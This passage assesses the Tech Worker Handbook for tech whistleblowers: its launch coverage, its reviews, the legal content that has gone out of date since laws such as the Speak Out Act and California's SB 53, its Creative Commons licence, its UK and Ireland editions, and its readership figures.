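The handbook launched the day after Haugen's testimony, and Fast Company opened its report with that testimony, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Pinterest whistleblower launches resources to help tech employees speak out*. Ozoma played down the attention, telling Hendrix that "hearings are just hearings". She also said that several organisations prominent in the Facebook coverage had shown no interest when she asked them to support the Silenced No More Act.

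### Press coverage and early reviews

Reporters seem to have known about the launch in advance. The technology news site Protocol had published *Being a tech whistleblower is dangerous and expensive* by 9:22 a.m. New York time that day, when Werdmuller (2021) linked to it on his blog. Axios, Business Insider and The Verge also covered the handbook's website that day. CNBC reported on it too, as did The New York Times in November.

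Coverage varied in emphasis. Protocol's headline was about the risks, and Axios included Ozoma's point that she was not calling on everyone to speak up. The Verge's *Pinterest whistleblower Ifeoma Ozoma has a new way for tech workers* (2021) described the Handbook as a site for employees "who want to go public with their stories". This description is narrower than Ozoma intended, because the Handbook is also for people who may decide to stay silent or report only to a regulator.

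The launch-day articles gave the handbook good publicity but are poor evidence of its quality. Axios quoted only Ozoma. Business Insider interviewed Ozoma and two contributors, Halgand-Mishra and Steinhorn. Neither outlet asked an outside lawyer whether the legal information was correct, and neither mentioned any fault in it.

Early reviews were brief and positive. Greg Wilson published a review, *The Tech Worker Handbook* (2021), two weeks after the launch. He found some parts "US-centric" but recommended the site for teaching undergraduates. He thought it would engage them much more than the usual ethics example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults killed patients in the 1980s. He planned to add the material to his own book, *Building Software Together*. People vs Big Tech, a campaign group, welcomed the Handbook in the week after its release as help for workers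 who stay silent because they do not see how to get through the process.

Branch, an online magazine about technology and climate, "highly recommends" the Handbook in *The Handbook Every Worker in Tech Needs to Read*. The article is closer to a reprint than a review, because most of its text comes from the Handbook's own pages and the magazine's contents list credits it to Ozoma. Of these three, only Wilson criticized the Handbook, and he did not examine its legal advice in detail.

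## How the Handbook has been updated and reused

Ozoma writes on the home page that the Handbook is "a living document" that will "likely grow and change", and invites tech workers and the organisations that support them to email contributions. By 2026 there was little sign that it had grown. The site has no revision dates, version numbers or list of changes, and it lists nobody as responsible for updating the text.

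The Ireland edition of The Signals Network's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing* comes closest to naming a maintainer for the Handbook. Its introduction says the Handbook "originated as an independent project owned and managed by" Ozoma, which identifies who ran it at the start but not who has maintained it since. The Signals Network also presents the Handbook as the US edition of its series of guides and takes feedback on the series at its own address. A reader who finds a mistake therefore has at least two places to report it, but no way to know who can correct the page.

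### Signs of age on the website

The Handbook's most obviously outdated sentence is about California's Silenced No More Act, which Ozoma helped to pass. In June 2026 the Contributors page still had the line that the Act "will allow" workers to talk about discrimination and harassment, and the Acknowledgments page had the same wording in August. The Act took effect on 1 January 2022, within three months of the Handbook's launch.

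Other parts of the Handbook stop at about the same time. The Signals Network gives the number of whistleblowers it supports "as of September 2021", and *Whistleblowing Reward Programs* has no SEC award totals after the 2020 fiscal year. In November 2025, the case histories listed alongside the *Glossary of Whistleblower Terminology* covered Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom in 2002, Erika Cheung at Theranos in 2015 and Susan Fowler at Uber in 2017. They did not include Frances Haugen, who testified against Facebook the day before the Handbook's launch.

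The Contributors page describes WIN as having "over 40 members and associates", while WIN's own Stories guide puts the number at "over 32". Both could be literally true. The two descriptions were most likely written at different times, but neither is dated, so the mismatch could easily have existed since launch day.

An editor could have corrected the Handbook's legal passages and left old sentences elsewhere, such as in a biography. At least one legal passage did change at some point. The Handbook and a shorter version, The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, both quote the employment lawyer Peter Rukin on NDAs. The shorter version describes clauses about a worker's experience on the job as "less likely to be enforceable" and refers to the "business information" that an employer can protect. In July 2026, the Handbook's NDA page instead had "may be less enforceable" and "proprietary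 business information". Someone may have tightened the website's wording after the launch, but it is just as possible that the shorter version came from an earlier draft.

One difference between the website and the PDF of the Legal guide looks more like an update. The PDF's contents list has a chapter on the US Congress, while the website has a page titled *Working with the US Congress or UK Parliament*, which includes the tip that a British MP is often easier to reach than a member of Congress. But The Signals Network's glossary of November 2021 already links to a page with that longer title, so if the British material was added later, it was added within weeks of the launch.

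### Three later laws

An outdated legal guide can do more harm than an old job title in a biography, because readers can't tell from the page that the law has changed. The newest source on the Handbook's NDA page is from August 2021, and since then at least three important US laws have changed what a tech worker can safely disclose.

President Biden signed the federal Speak Out Act in December 2022. Under the Act, courts will not enforce an NDA or non-disparagement clause to silence a worker about a sexual harassment or sexual assault dispute if the worker signed it before the dispute arose, typically when hired. The Act does not cover an NDA signed later as part of a settlement.

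Washington State, home of Amazon and Microsoft, passed its own Silenced No More Act in 2022. The law is broader and covers illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation and wage violations as well as sexual assault. It also applies to agreements that workers signed at hiring or during employment before it took effect that June, but not to earlier settlements.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. This part of the law doesn't cover most staff at those companies. It protects the covered employees when they report a serious danger to the public, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or specified people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting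 channel and send a monthly update to the person who made the report.

The Handbook's NDA page doesn't mention any of these laws or the California act that Ozoma co-sponsored, although it quotes her on why companies keep using NDAs. For workplace misconduct in California, it refers readers to the Department of Fair Employment and Housing, which the state renamed the Civil Rights Department in 2022.

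For example, a software engineer in Seattle might have signed an NDA when she was hired in 2019 and later faced racist treatment. Washington law now voids the agreement to the extent that it would stop her from talking about conduct she reasonably believes was illegal discrimination. The Handbook says only that such clauses may be less enforceable and that a lawyer can assess them. This makes her legal position look weaker than it is, so she is more likely to stay silent unnecessarily than to break a contract by mistake.

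An AI safety researcher faces the opposite risk. The Legal guide's table of options includes the press and regulators, but SB 53 does not protect a disclosure to a journalist. Other laws might, depending on the facts, and she would need a lawyer to find out. The Handbook's general advice on internal reporting is also less reliable for her. In The Tech Worker Handbook's *Reporting Internally & Being Retaliated Against at Work*, The Signals Network warns that a company's central reporting office "usually isn't the best place" to seek tangible change. That may still be true of her employer's office, but reporting there can now qualify her for a specific legal protection.

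The same page names no statute on retaliation, which has kept it from going out of date. Its suggestion that a union could raise a concern without identifying the worker is as useful now as in 2021. But a worker who has just been demoted also needs to know which law to rely on and how long she has to file a claim. A new handbook could keep practical advice and legal rules on separate pages and date the legal ones, so that its maintainers know which pages to check each year.

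### People who have moved

The Handbook is meant to double as a contact list, but some of the affiliations it gives may also be out of date. In October 2026 the Media guide still introduced Amber Scorah as partner and president of Lioness. AIWI, the AI Whistleblowing Institute, lists her as co-founder and director of storytelling at Psst, another organisation that supports whistleblowers, though she could hold both posts. Meredith Whittaker's biography still lists her at the AI Now Institute, but in September 2022 she became president of the Signal Foundation, whose messaging app the Legal guide recommends.

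A worker can find either of them with a quick search. The Ireland guide has a more serious problem, because it tells readers who need help to send an encrypted email to Jennifer Gibson at an address in her name. AIWI now lists Gibson as a co-founder of Psst and describes her job as The Signals Network's legal director in the past tense. A worker who writes to the old address might get no answer, or might reach someone they did not intend to tell. The Signals Network's series page now gives its legal team's shared address, which is safer for a document that people may download and keep for years.

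### What the licence allows

Ozoma published the Handbook under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy, translate, change or sell the text without asking, provided they credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Anyone who publishes an adaptation must also release it on the same terms, a condition called "share alike" (SA). The home page mentions "proper attribution" but indicates the share-alike condition only through the licence's abbreviation, so a newcomer could miss it.

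The licence also covers only what the contributors had the right to license. Much of the Legal guide is quoted from books and Business Insider, and others hold the copyright in those passages. Anyone republishing the whole guide would have to consider separately whether they may reprint them.

Much of the reuse has come from the Handbook's own contributors. In November 2021 The Signals Network issued the *Essentials*, short documents on single topics drawn from the Legal guide. One covers NDAs, another co-workers and unions, and a third is the glossary, with links back to the full Handbook. Its leaflet, *Five Things Every Potential Big Tech Whistleblower Should Know* (2021), urges people to read the Handbook "before moving forward". These are easier to share than a 93-page guide. WIN hosts the PDF of the Legal guide in its online library, so a copy would survive if the Handbook's website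 disappeared.

The Signals Network had compiled the legal text and WIN was a partner, so both could probably have done this without an open licence. Reuse by outsiders is a better test of the licence, and they have mostly taken the introductory pages. Donestech, a feminist technology group in Catalonia, reposted the home page with its licence notice. The magazine Branch published a shortened version with a few lines about each guide, but changed a question about speaking to a reporter "on background" to say "in the background". "On background" is a journalism term, which the Legal guide's glossary defines as letting a reporter use information without attributing it to the source. A reader who used Branch's wording with a journalist might not get that protection.

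Copies also do not change when the original does. If Ozoma corrected the NDA page, somebody would still have to replace the WIN-hosted PDF and the *Essentials*. The licence lets any union, law clinic or charity publish an updated US edition without her permission. Nobody appears to have done so, and the main obstacle is presumably the cost of the legal work.

### The UK and Ireland guides

The only new editions are for other countries. In its October 2021 launch notice, The Signals Network promised that it and Amnesty International would produce more legal resources for the United States and other tech hubs "in the coming months". The UK and Ireland guides came out almost two years later, on 27 September 2023, and *TSN announces new tech whistleblowing guides for U.K., Ireland* (2023) does not name Amnesty as a partner.

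WIN and the British whistleblowing charity Protect worked with The Signals Network on the UK edition. Protect's *A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing* describes the three organisations as having drafted it in partnership. Paras Gorasia, an employment barrister, reviewed it. For the Irish edition, The Signals Network worked with Lauren Kierans, a barrister and law lecturer at Maynooth University. Both guides state the lawyer's role more clearly than the US guide, which thanks 17 people jointly.

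Luminate Projects Limited funded both new editions. Luminate is another of the Omidyars' philanthropic organisations and was part of Omidyar Network until 2018, so the money for the original and the new editions came from the same family. The announcement gives no amount.

Much of the Handbook carried over to the Ireland guide, which has its own counterparts to the personal assessment, the budget and team templates, and the fifteen lessons. The legal material is new. Irish law is easier to explain than the law in the Handbook because one statute, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, covers workers in the public, private and non-profit sectors. The guide covers the Act as amended in 2022.

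It sets out who counts as a worker, including contractors, agency staff, volunteers and job applicants. Someone in Thomas le Bonniec's position, employed in Ireland by an Apple subcontractor, could use it to work through a disclosure step by step. He must have learned the information through work and reasonably believe that it tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act. A complaint that affects only him would not normally qualify. He does not have to go to his employer first. If the case reaches court, the court would presume that his disclosure was protected unless the employer proved otherwise.

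The guide also explains the law's limits. An employer need not follow up an anonymous report unless it thinks that appropriate or another law requires it, but an official body designated to receive disclosures must treat the report like any other. A worker who wins a retaliation claim can lose up to 25% of the compensation if getting the wrongdoing investigated was not the main reason for speaking out. The US guide, assembled largely from interviews and extracts, rarely explains a single law so methodically.

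By June 2026 the series still consisted of the US, UK and Ireland editions. There was no sign of a new edition from 2025 or 2026, or of one for AI workers. The Signals Network was asking for donations to continue developing the guides, and the Knight Foundation, a US funder of journalism, was doubling each gift. A revised US edition may therefore depend on fundraising.

### Newer stories and AI

At the launch, the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) also announced that it would add stories to the Stories guide, which it called the Whistleblowers' Corner, and make the guide a permanent part of its own website "in due course". The Contributors page is supposed to name every whistleblower who shared a story, but in June 2026 it still credited only Clarissa Redwine and le Bonniec for that guide. The Corner was still on the Handbook's site in July and does not seem to be on WIN's, although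 WIN could have published the material there under another name.

In March 2026, AIWI published a more recent collection of 22 whistleblower cases from AI and tech companies, six named and 16 anonymous, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026). The cases cover the support the whistleblowers received and what they lost by speaking out. One whistleblower's safety reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. An editor of the Handbook could link to the collection without interviewing anyone.

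AI has also created a risk that the Handbook's authors had little reason to consider in 2021. A worker may now describe her situation to a chatbot before she finds a lawyer or a handbook. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* warns that entering sensitive information about employment or fraud into an AI system can have legal repercussions. The Handbook's advice to keep whistleblowing off company devices is still sound, but it does not cover what she can safely tell a chatbot on her own phone.

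### How many people have used it

The only readership figure comes from The Signals Network's profile on Idealist, a job site for non-profits. The profile gives a total of over 50,000 views since October 2021 in a sentence that also mentions the organisation's work on the Handbook's legal section, so it is unclear whether the figure covers that section or the whole Handbook.

The profile is undated, but it refers to a *Time* investigation into Facebook content moderation in Kenya as recent. *Time* published that investigation in February 2022, so the 50,000 views probably date from the Handbook's first year or so, which included a burst of press coverage at the launch. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people read the Handbook now.

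The number of views may also differ from the number of readers, because someone who opened ten pages of the Legal guide could count as ten views and someone who read the PDF on WIN's site might not be counted at all. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, has listed the Handbook since launch day and marks it "active", but the entry was last modified in May 2024 and doesn't show how many people followed it.

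It is harder to measure whether the Handbook helped anyone, partly because its readers have good reason to avoid being tracked. The Signals Network reports that requests for its help more than tripled in 2025, with tech and AI making up 11% of the cases it supported, but it does not link the increase to the Handbook. The Signals Network and the other contributors could learn more by asking people who contact them, once it is safe, whether they had read the Handbook and what they did differently because of it.
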